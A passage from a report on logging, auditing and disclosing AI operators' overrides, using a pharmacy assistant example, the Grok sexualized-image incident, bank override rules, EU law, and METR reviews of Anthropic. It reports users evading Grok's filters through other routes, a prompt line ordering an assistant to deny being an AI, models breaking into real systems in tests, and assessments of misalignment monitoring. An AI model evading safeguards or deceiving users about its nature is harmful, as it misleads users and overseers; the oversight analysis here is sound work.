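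Companies seldom supply the missing details themselves. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found responses for 48 of the database's 962 incidents, and for only 5.8% of those added since the tagging began. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* asks companies to explain what happened, why, and how they are preventing a repeat. It gives two real examples, a response about a security robot that collided with a toddler and one about fake Facebook accounts, and criticizes both for including little or nothing on prevention.

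### Linking incidents to change records

The pharmacy can do better with its own incidents because it knows what it changed. Suppose that on November 12 a parent asks about the children's syrup by its brand name, and the assistant gives the old dose, which is now twice the right one. The prompt lists the new strength only under the medicine's generic name. Staff add the brand name, but the same thing happens four weeks later.

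| Field | First incident | Second incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the answer | November 12, 19:40 UTC | December 10, 08:15 UTC |
| Live configuration | 46 | 52 |
| Possible causes | Record 117, which left out the brand name | Record 126, a rollback to configuration 46 on December 9 |
| Response | Record 121, which added the brand name | Record 127, which put that line back |
| Retest | November 13: old dose in 0 of 200 answers | December 10: old dose in 0 of 200 answers |
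| Did it return? | Yes, on December 10 | Check on January 11 |

Without these links, somebody might conclude that record 121 had failed and rewrite a line that worked. In fact the rollback had removed it.

Staff can look up the live configuration from the number the app stamped on the conversation. Under "possible causes" they should list every recent change that could have affected the answer, including any the supplier made, and test each one. If the stored question gets the right dose under configuration 51 and the old dose under 52, the rollback very likely caused the error.

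An override can be a response to one incident and a possible cause of another, so each change record needs links to the incident that prompted it and to any it may have caused. Anyone considering loosening a filter can then see which incident led a colleague to tighten it.

Staff also need a rule for when two incidents count as the same failure. The database's test for variants is a good start, but it requires similar causes, and staff don't know the cause when they first log an incident. The pharmacy should immediately link incidents that look alike and remove the link if the causes turn out to differ.

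### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

In early January 2026, people used Grok to undress others, including children, in photographs without their consent, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that this happened thousands of times an hour at the peak.

On January 14, after a limit the week before, the company announced "technological measures" against editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the measures restricted "the Grok account", which replies to posts on X. They applied to all X users, including paying ones. The company did not describe the measures, but a change made this quickly was probably an override rather than a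 retrained model.

Several outsiders then tested Grok or studied its output.

| Date | Who | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | Reuters | Asked the chatbot to sexualize photos of clothed reporters | Images in 45 of 55 cases |
| January 19 | AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | Analyzed 2,000 user conversations | An "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity |
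| January 20 | Euronews | Asked for a sexual image | No image |
| January 27–28 | Reuters | Repeated its test with a new batch of prompts | Images in 29 of 43 cases |

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and each other, telling it that the subjects had not consented. The fuller version in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, adds that Grok produced 17 of its first 45 images after a reporter had said they would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time, so a filter that stops such requests was clearly possible.

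Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in the same large numbers, so the fix seems to have worked, at least partly, where it applied. The reporters got their images from the chatbot, and AI Forensics likewise found that people could get around the restrictions through Grok's website or its image tool, Grok Imagine. There is no evidence that the failure had ever stopped in those places, so calling it a recurrence would be misleading. An operator that mistakes a fix that is too narrow for one that has broken may spend days repairing a working filter while the failure continues elsewhere.

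Grok produced the requested image in 82% of Reuters' first round of tests and 67% of its second. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if Grok's behavior had not changed. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what they had changed between the rounds. The reporters had not tested Grok before January 14, so they couldn't measure how much the restrictions achieved. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. The other 17 included error messages and pictures of different people, which a filter or an ordinary fault might have caused.

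The Euronews test is the least informative. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that the chatbot declined the request and responded that such images could no longer be reliably generated. Reuters got 29 such images a week later. A model's description of its own restrictions is just more generated text, and one refusal is weak evidence about a system that refuses a third of the time. AI Forensics had a much larger sample, but it covered what users were doing with Grok. Its result doesn't show how many requests Grok refused, or how many of the pictures were of real people.

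No regulator appears to have published a retest of its own. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, issued an update on its Grok investigation in October. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26, and on December 3 Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still discussed its outcome as a future event. Vergnolle also found that X had left Grok out of all three of its annual reports on its platform's risks.

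The OECD monitor's entry on Reuters' findings, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), lists the industry, the type of harm and the people affected ("general public"), but readers have to go to the articles to learn what the fix covered. The AI-written summary says that Grok "bypasses safeguards", although the announced restriction was on the public account and the reporters were using the chatbot.

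### What aviation does differently

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where specialists investigate accidents and publish their findings, but the database has no investigators. Richards and colleagues point to one AI incident that was investigated, the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. A researcher identified 24 sources of risk from that case. Most press reports have too little technical detail for this kind of analysis.

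The aviation industry also learns from mistakes that hurt nobody. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, but a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has the power to punish the people who report. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which the program excludes. Someone who breaks a rule by mistake can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, if they have had no violation in the past five years.

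Collecting honest accounts and punishing people are hard to do in one system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries and found that systems with both goals are rare, since people won't volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest a separate channel for each goal in AI incident reporting. Turri and Dzombak suggest that anonymous submission could encourage people to report AI incidents while no law requires it.

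At the pharmacy, removing names would hide very little, because only a few people can change a threshold and the change log records who did. The engineer who typed 0.85 instead of 0.75 needs another kind of protection, such as a written promise from the chain not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly. The report should go to someone outside the engineer's line of management. The promise shouldn't cover people who alter the log to hide what they did.

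Confidential reports can show that a problem exists, but NASA warns against using them to estimate how common it is. People choose whether to report, and NASA does not verify most of what they write. The protection from penalties also gives people more reason to report a broken rule than a hazard that wasn't their fault.

Researchers know roughly what share of some aviation events gets reported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Researchers can use a figure like that to correct a count for the missing cases, but they have no such figure for the AI incident databases.

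### Why counts of reports are not failure rates

Suppose a database lists ten incidents for a famous assistant that had 100 million conversations, and four for an obscure one that had 10 million over the same period. The famous assistant has more listed incidents but a lower rate, 0.1 per million conversations compared with 0.4. If journalists noticed half of the famous assistant's failures but only a tenth of the obscure one's, the true rates are 0.2 and 4 per million, so the obscure assistant fails 20 times as often. An outsider usually knows neither the number of conversations nor the share of failures that reach the press.

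Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories to be overrepresented, and they warn against treating incident counts as safety rates. Attention also changes over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides its themes into those whose share of coverage is growing, shrinking or intermittent. A theme's share can shrink because journalists have turned to other topics, even if the harm continues.

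The databases also count incidents differently. In the AI Incident Database, one incident number can cover a whole campaign, so thousands of Grok images might count as one incident. The OECD's software may list one event twice if coverage continues after the fourth day. It treated Reuters' test as a separate incident, whereas editors at the AI Incident Database would probably attach the article to an existing one, since they normally exclude failures that occur only in a test.

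The pharmacy's internal reports have the same weaknesses. After the father's screenshot of a refusal spreads, complaints about refusals might rise from 40 a week to 200 because customers have learned that others are annoyed too. If the filter is still blocking about 17,600 questions a week, it probably hasn't become stricter. Complaints can also fall without the filter becoming less strict, because customers give up on complaining.

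### Turning other operators' incidents into tests

An operator can still learn a lot from a single well-documented incident. Richards and colleagues mention a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. The pharmacy sells laxatives and slimming products, so its assistant could plausibly make a similar mistake. A pharmacist could write 20 questions in which a customer hints at an eating disorder, and the team could test the current configuration and every proposed one on them to look for failures before a customer encounters one.

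Grok's case suggests that staff should also test an override by trying the same request several times through every route a customer can use, such as the app, the website and any older version of the app that still works.

These tests check for the symptom and may miss the cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. So another company's fix may not suit the pharmacy, even if the failure looks identical.

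Tests drawn only from these databases would also push an operator toward filters that are too strict. The AI Incident Database normally leaves out ordinary inconvenience, including cases where a product failed to answer, so parents who couldn't get a paracetamol dose will rarely appear in it. It also doesn't usually count a near miss if a built-in safeguard worked as intended. For every test based on a public incident, the pharmacy should add a few harmless questions that its own filter has wrongly blocked, and require a new configuration to do well on both kinds of test.

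## Auditing the log and reviewing overrides as a group

Once the pharmacy chain links its incidents to its change records, staff will consult the log whenever something goes wrong, so it has to be complete and accurate. Somebody outside the app team should check it every quarter. If the first audit takes place in mid-January 2027 and covers October to December, the auditor can still read the 500 blocked questions behind the new threshold on the children's medicines page. Staff may delete those questions after January 29.

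### Looking for changes that nobody logged

The auditor first exports the live configuration directly from the cloud provider and compares it with the latest one in the log. The app team's copy isn't suitable because it may come from the log. The comparison should cover the system prompt, the threshold on every page, the model and classifier versions, the tools and the default settings. Any difference is a failure. For instance, the sleeping-pill page might be running at 0.70 when its last record gives 0.60, even if the log's hash chain is intact.

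The auditor should repeat the comparison for every group of users, including staff and contractors. Anthropic's filters were off for some contractors for eleven months, and a check of ordinary accounts would have found nothing wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, the gap led Anthropic to retroactively raise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

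A comparison in January can't reveal a change that somebody made in November and reversed a week later. To find such changes, the auditor needs the cloud provider's record of who altered which setting, and should match each alteration to an entry in the log. If the provider keeps no such record, the auditor can look for days when refusals jumped but nobody logged a change.

### Rebuilding what was live on a past date

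Next, the auditor picks ten past moments at random and tries to work out from the log alone what was live at each. It also helps to add a few moments chosen because they are hard to reconstruct, such as the morning after a rollback.

At 8 a.m. on December 10, the prompt for the pharmacy's assistant lacked the syrup's brand name because a rollback the day before had removed it. If the person who logged the rollback wrote only "rolled back", an auditor who rebuilds the prompt by applying the records in order will leave the brand name in. With the rebuilt prompt, the assistant will then give the right dose, even though a parent got the old dose that morning. The auditor can catch this error by running stored questions from that morning through the rebuilt configuration and comparing the answers with the originals. The reconstruction also fails if two records conflict about which change came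 first, or if nobody kept the full text of the old prompt.

Ten successful reconstructions are only limited evidence that the log is accurate. If the log were wrong for 26% of the period, reconstructions of ten random moments would still all be correct one time in 20. With 30 moments, a log that was wrong for about 10% of the period would pass equally often.

### Tracing records to their evidence

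The auditor then takes every record of a loosened safety filter, plus a random sample of the others, and follows each one to its evidence, its approval and its result. For the children's page, this means:

- rereading perhaps 50 of the 500 blocked questions, to see whether about 45 are harmless, as the pharmacists reported
- checking that Barrow approved the change before it went live at 10:00 UTC on November 3
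- counting the refusals in the week of November 9 again from the traffic data, instead of accepting the number that Lindqvist entered on November 17.

Some failures are obvious from a single record, such as a dead link to the evidence, an approval dated after the release, or a review date that passed without an entry. Others appear only when the auditor looks at many records together. If Barrow approved each of 15 changes within a minute of the request, Barrow probably didn't read them. If every result equals its prediction, somebody may have copied the predictions into the results.

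### Emergency edits and expired overrides

For each emergency edit, the auditor compares the time of the change with the time of the review. A review fails if it missed the chain's deadline of five working days, if the edit's author led it, or if it ended without a decision. The auditor should also check that each edit really was an emergency. If a quarter of all changes are labeled emergencies, either the assistant has serious problems or staff are using the label to avoid waiting for approval.

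Finally, the auditor checks whether each override past its expiry date is still active. If the audit were in February, the 0.75 threshold on the children's page would fail unless Barrow had renewed it or the app team had restored 0.60. A renewal can also fail if the person renewing it pasted in last year's reason without looking at new evidence. Cautious emergency edits stay in force after their deadline, so the auditor fails those only if nobody responded to the alarm.

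### When to remove an old override

The expiry date should depend on the reason for the change. A notice about a flu clinic can expire when the clinic ends. A line that works around a fault in the supplier's model should be reviewed when the supplier releases a new version. A pharmacy's telephone number needs no expiry date, though someone should check once a year that it's right.

Old overrides make new ones harder to test. If the chain adds 30 overrides a year and never removes any, it will have 90 after three years. Those 90 form 4,005 pairs that might affect each other, for example by giving contradictory instructions. Half as many overrides would form only 990 pairs.

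Removing an override is also an override, so it needs a record and a prediction. Suppose the supplier releases a model that has learned the syrup's new strength. Staff could remove the strength from a test copy's prompt and ask 200 questions about the syrup. Even if all 200 answers are right, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, which is a lot when an error means a double dose. The line stating the strength is short and accurate, so the chain should keep it. An old instruction to sound more cheerful is a much better candidate for removal, because a mistaken removal would only make a few answers duller.

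### How banks treat manual adjustments

Banks have long had to manage people who change the results of models. For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applicants and normally refuse those who score below a cutoff. The underwriter, the employee who decides on the loan, sometimes approves one of them anyway. Banks call this an override, but it is more like a pharmacist correcting one answer than like an AI operator's override. A bank may also raise a model's estimate of losses for a whole group of loans, for instance because the model has no data on a new tax. This is usually called an overlay, and it is closer to what an AI operator does.

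For 15 years, the best-known US rules on auditing override logs and reviewing overrides as a group came from joint guidance by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC (2011) told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides performed. A model often needed revision if its override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved the results. The second sign is easy to overlook. If a team's corrections nearly always help, the team is doing its job well, but the model keeps making predictable mistakes and should be fixed.

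The 2011 guidance is no longer a current US requirement, though being replaced doesn't make its reasoning about overrides any weaker. On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which has no passage on tracking overrides. The new guidance mentions overlays and adjustments only as possible responses when a model performs badly. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, and banks that ignore it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the older documents withdrawn at the same time, including an examiners' booklet and 1997 guidance on credit scoring, and announces a plan to request information on banks' use of AI.

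One part of the new US text does suit an operator that rents its model. Under it, sound practice for a bank that customizes a vendor's model includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the adjustments.

The British rules are more demanding. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its term "post-model adjustments" covers both overlays and overrides. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to:

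- justify each adjustment and decide in advance how it will know when to reduce or remove it
- show decision-makers the model's results both with and without the adjustment
- have somebody independent review it, including the underlying cause
- set triggers so that prolonged use leads to a check of the model and a plan to fix it
- consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean that the model's design is flawed.

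*Input and Output Overrides*, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), requires limits on how often and how much staff override a model. If staff frequently and materially override a model's results, the bank must recalibrate or replace the model.

A hard limit would be risky for an AI operator, because a team that had used up its allowance might leave a dangerous answer uncorrected. The British trigger is easier to copy. The pharmacy could require staff to look for a lasting fix after a third override for the same fault, or a third renewal of one override. Suppose staff have added seven lines in a year because the assistant didn't connect brand names with the medicines they contain. Each line worked, but there are thousands of brand names. Connecting the assistant to the chain's own list of medicines would probably fix those seven mistakes and prevent the next one.

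The number of overrides also depends on who complains. The 2011 guidance warned that people who use a model seldom challenge results that favor them. At the pharmacy, parents complain when they are refused, but people who got help taking an overdose do not, so staff are likely to loosen the filter more often than they tighten it. The auditor should count the two kinds of change separately. Twelve changes in one direction and none in the other may be justified, but nobody would notice the pattern by reviewing them one at a time.

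### A quarterly review of 40 overrides

The pharmacy makes about 30 overrides a year, too few for a useful quarterly success rate. Suppose instead that an airline overrode its booking assistant 40 times in three months. Reviewers could assess 18 of the overrides and found that eight had helped, six had no detectable effect and four had hurt. They marked the other 22 "cannot be assessed".

The airline could say that 44% of its overrides helped (8 of 18) or that 20% did (8 of 40). The first figure leaves out the 22 unknown cases, and the second counts them all as unhelpful. If all 22 helped, the true figure would be 75%.

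Even the 44% is imprecise. If the 18 were a random sample of the airline's overrides, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 66%. The interval for the share that hurt, 22%, would be about 9% to 45%. If 11 out of 18 overrides succeeded the next quarter, that would be weak evidence of improvement, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about a third of the time.

The 18 were not a random sample, however, because some kinds of override are much easier to assess.

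| Kind of override | Made | Assessed | Helped | No detectable effect | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter thresholds | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| New facts, such as baggage fees | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Tone and length of answers | 16 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency edits | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Reviewers assessed nearly all the threshold changes but only a quarter of the edits to tone, because they could test a threshold change by replaying the same questions through the filter. If the unassessed overrides of each kind helped as often as the assessed ones, about 12 of the 40 helped, or 29%. That estimate is shaky because it relies on four edits to tone and two emergency edits, but it shows how much the 44% depends on which overrides the reviewers assessed.

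Failures can also go uncounted. Suppose the airline withdrew three of the 22 overrides within two days because customers complained. Nobody had time to measure their effects properly, so the airline recorded them as "cannot be assessed", although they probably did harm. Counting them as harmful would raise the harmful share from 4 of 18 (22%) to 7 of 21 (33%).

The best remedy is to choose some overrides for a full assessment before anybody knows how they will turn out. The airline could draw ten of each quarter's 40 overrides at random and test each with a holdback group or a paired replay, however likely its author thinks it is to help. The estimate would still be vague after one quarter. If four of the ten helped, the interval for the success rate would run from 17% to 69%. After a year, with 16 successes out of 40, it would narrow to between 26% and 55%, and this time the estimate would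 apply to all the airline's overrides because the sample was random.

Banks use a similar method for decisions whose results they would otherwise never see. When underwriters reject many applicants whom the model would have accepted, FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests approving a small portion anyway to learn whether the rejections were justified. FICO has an interest in showing that underwriters should trust the credit scores it sells, but the method is sound. An airline could let the AI answer a small portion of blocked questions about refunds, but the pharmacy couldn't safely do the same with questions about overdoses.

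The airline should act on the verdicts even though the overall rate is uncertain. It should remove the four overrides that hurt and most of the six that had no detectable effect. It should also stop editing tone until it has a way to test the edits, since it made 16 and can't show that any of them helped.

### Why not score the people who made them?

Each record includes the engineer's name, so a manager could easily calculate a success rate for every engineer, but the rates would be almost meaningless. If one engineer succeeded in one of four assessed overrides and another in two of three, the 95% intervals for their success rates would be roughly 5% to 70% and 21% to 94%. As with demand planners, the first engineer may also have had harder cases.

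The effect on the log would be worse. An engineer whose bonus depends on the rate has good reason to record a harmful change as "cannot be assessed" instead of "hurt", and to change settings without recording it at all. The chain would lose the evidence it needs to find out which kinds of change work.

Reviewers can still use names to ask people about their overrides. FICO advises lenders to find out why an underwriter frequently overrides the score. The underwriter may misunderstand the score or know something the model doesn't account for. At the pharmacy, someone who writes half the prompt edits may be the only person who reads the complaints.

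### Who should do the audit

The auditor must not have made or approved any of the changes, which rules out Lindqvist and Barrow. The auditor also needs enough technical skill to export a configuration without the app team's help, and direct access to someone who can order a repair. Few internal auditors at a pharmacy chain have that skill, so the chain might pair an auditor with an engineer from another department.

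Under the new US guidance, a bank's internal auditors evaluate whether its practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, usually without repeating the model testing. This division of labor is sensible for the pharmacy too. Its auditor need only check whether the people who chose the 0.75 threshold had the evidence they claimed, without deciding whether it was the right threshold.

An auditor also needs to see the raw material. A recent review shows why, although it covered a safety assessment rather than a change log. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the chance that its models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, and describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"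 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An equally skilled reader of the public report could not have reached that view. A summary stating that the alarms work could mislead the pharmacy's auditor in the same way, so the auditor should ask to see the cases the alarms missed.

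That review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could not pick their own sample. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

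In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the public learns what a better-informed reader thinks but can't check the reasoning.

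Preparing for an outside reviewer can expose mistakes. Over the summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed only while collecting material for METR that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If an auditor asks the pharmacy for every configuration since October, instead of a selection, the pharmacy may make a similar discovery before the audit begins.

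*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a real check because it has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges is right about the authority, since an auditor that depends on a company's permission can't force the company to do anything. But METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, so it doesn't simply approve whatever the company does.

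The objection applies even more to an internal auditor, whose salary the company pays. The pharmacy can reduce the problem by having the auditor report to the board rather than the head of the app team, and by hiring an outsider once a year to repeat part of the work. The outsider's contract should guarantee access until the audit is finished and let the outsider choose which records to open.

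## What to disclose to users, customers and regulators

The pharmacy chain's outside auditor can open any record in the log, but customers and government agencies usually see only what the chain chooses to show them. The law sometimes limits that choice. Few of the rules mention prompts or thresholds, but changing either can still break one.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Start | Can a single edit matter? |
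|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: people must know they are talking to an AI | Providers of chatbots | August 2, 2026 | Yes, if a prompt line tells the assistant to pose as a human |
| EU AI Act: ban on AI that makes nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Mainly providers | December 2, 2026 | Yes, if it removes the filter that prevents them |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Providers and business users of, for example, hiring tools | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Yes, if it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose |
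| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Model developers that sign it | July 10, 2025 (voluntary) | Only if it undermines the company's argument that the model is safe enough |
| US Executive Order 14319 | Sellers of language models to federal agencies | July 2025, with guidance in December | Only through the contract |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | January 1, 2026 | Only if it breaks the company's own safety framework |

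### EU rules that already apply

Under the AI Act, a provider is roughly the company that offers an AI system under its own name. The pharmacy is probably the provider of its assistant, even though it rents the model. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that put systems on the EU market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

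Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A single line in a system prompt can break this rule. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and found one with the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." About 40% of the products had at least one instruction that the auditors judged to be against users' interests, though many of those instructions are probably legal.

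The newest rule, which took effect on December 2, 2026, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act. A provider can break the ban unintentionally if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, which may include prompt guardrails and content filters. An operator that switches off such a filter could therefore turn a legal product into a banned one.

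Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. A log of each report's date and the response to it would be useful evidence that they did. The ban is narrower than the restriction X announced for Grok in January, because it doesn't apply to pictures that leave intimate parts covered, as most bikini pictures do.

### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

Most of the Act's record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. The EU had planned to start enforcing many of them in August 2026 but postponed them because technical standards were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The pharmacy's assistant doesn't obviously fit the list of uses, but it might count as a medical device if it advises individual patients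 on treatment. The chain should ask a lawyer about this well before 2028.

Once these duties apply, a high-risk system must automatically log events that help people spot risks and monitor how it works. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers also need a procedure for managing modifications and must document relevant changes over the system's life. The pharmacy's change log would supply much of this. The Act doesn't require anyone to predict what an edit will do, or to check later whether it helped.

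In practice, the duties to monitor systems after release and report serious incidents probably start on the later dates too. The EU did not name the chapter containing these duties in the postponement, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that define those systems. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027.

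A provider will generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone died. If the same company made both the model and the system, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Even outside an investigation, an emergency edit to stop the harm can destroy the same evidence, so staff should save the complete configuration before making one.

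### When an override is a substantial modification

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change, however short, that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool whose assessment covered rejection thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70. Moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 is then a planned change. Adding a prompt line that tells the tool to mark down applicants with employment gaps is much riskier, because nobody assessed the tool with that line and it could disadvantage women who took parental leave. If the line makes the tool noncompliant, it is a substantial modification and the provider needs a new assessment. If an employer that bought the tool added the line, the employer could take on the provider's duties.

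Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union's amending regulation doesn't specify whether editing a prompt counts as changing the design. Until guidance settles this, companies have a reason to leave a bad prompt alone or to describe a big change as a small one. A complete copy of the configuration from the start date would at least let a regulator see what has changed since.

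Operators should keep change records for much longer than six months. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain documents and explain how a system works, and can fine the company for misleading answers. It can impose penalties up to five years after a violation, or after a continuing violation ends.

### Codes, contracts and older laws

The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models has a safety chapter for the most advanced ones. Under it, a developer writes a specification of how its model should behave, including the system prompt, and gives it to the model's evaluators. Neumann and colleagues point out that the code doesn't require prompt versions, a change log or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. A company could therefore give evaluators one prompt and replace it the next day. The developer does have to update its safety report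 if something materially undermines the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Presumably, switching off a major filter would require an update but changing a line about tone would not.

Executive Order 14319 allows US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can support its claim of neutrality by disclosing its system prompt. Guidance from December 2025 lets agencies ask for more, including details of what a reseller has added to someone else's model. But Neumann and colleagues found that the guidance leaves system prompts out of its section on evaluations, as if reading them were enough. Vendors don't have to report each edit. But the order requires contracts to include its principles, so a vendor could be in breach if it makes a partisan edit after the sale, such as the one that told Grok to ignore sources that say Musk and Trump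 spread misinformation.

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. An override leaves the model unchanged, so it probably doesn't require a new report. It could still lead to a penalty if it breaks the company's framework, for example by switching off a biology filter that the framework promised.

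Older laws can matter more to a company like the pharmacy. Lin and colleagues describe a tribunal that held a company responsible after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and a Shanghai court that jailed two developers for rewriting prompts so that an AI companion would produce prohibited content. In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

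Staff should assume that a regulator may one day read their change records. They should not respond by writing less, because a record that gives no reason for loosening a filter will look worse in an investigation than one with a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong.

Some public bodies already go further with their own systems. Among the policy documents that Neumann and colleagues reviewed, the closest to this report's change log comes from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency. In a trial that uses language models to evaluate supplier applications, the agency applies change controls to its prompts as well as its models and data, so that it can document how it reached its results.

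### What published prompts leave out

Some companies publish their prompts though no law requires it. Anthropic posts dated versions, and xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts but seems not to have kept the public copy up to date. *Configuration, Not Conscience* tested how much published prompts reveal by comparing five of Anthropic's with leaked prompts for the same models.

| Model | Words in official prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Share of official text found in the leak |
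|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

In four of the five pairs, the leaked file contains most of the official text, so the official versions seem accurate but very incomplete. They also give a misleading picture of what the instructions cover. Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the official text but only 8.9% of the leaked text, while tools and procedures make up 17.1% of the official text and 57.2% of the leaked text. Based on average lengths, the official prompts have roughly 1,100 words on safety and 500 on tools, while the leaked ones have roughly 1,800 and 11,600. Someone who reads only the official prompt sees perhaps half of the safety rules and very few of the rules on searching, running code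 or handling files.

Leaked text is unreliable, however, because outsiders extracted or reconstructed it and may have missed or altered passages. *Configuration, Not Conscience* drew on 407 prompts from four public collections, and 341 of them had no close match in another collection to check against. The low figure for Sonnet 4.6 could mean the leak is wrong or comes from a different version. The program that sorted passages by subject also made mistakes. It sorted 35 of 48 test passages correctly, but only four of six on tools and four of six on safety.

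Paixão and colleagues provide better evidence that companies leave a lot of tool text unpublished. They intercepted Claude Code requests, which consisted mostly of tool descriptions. Claude Code is a different product, but this evidence doesn't rely on leaks.

Leaks are even less useful for tracking changes. Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,424 words from one official Opus prompt to the next, counting a replaced word as both a removal and an addition. By the same count, the average was 15,049 in a series of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period. Between the leaked prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 16,946 words appeared and 9,959 disappeared. Some of those changes may be real, but someone may also have captured a prompt with more tools switched on.

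The study also searched all 407 prompts for pairs of instructions that might conflict.

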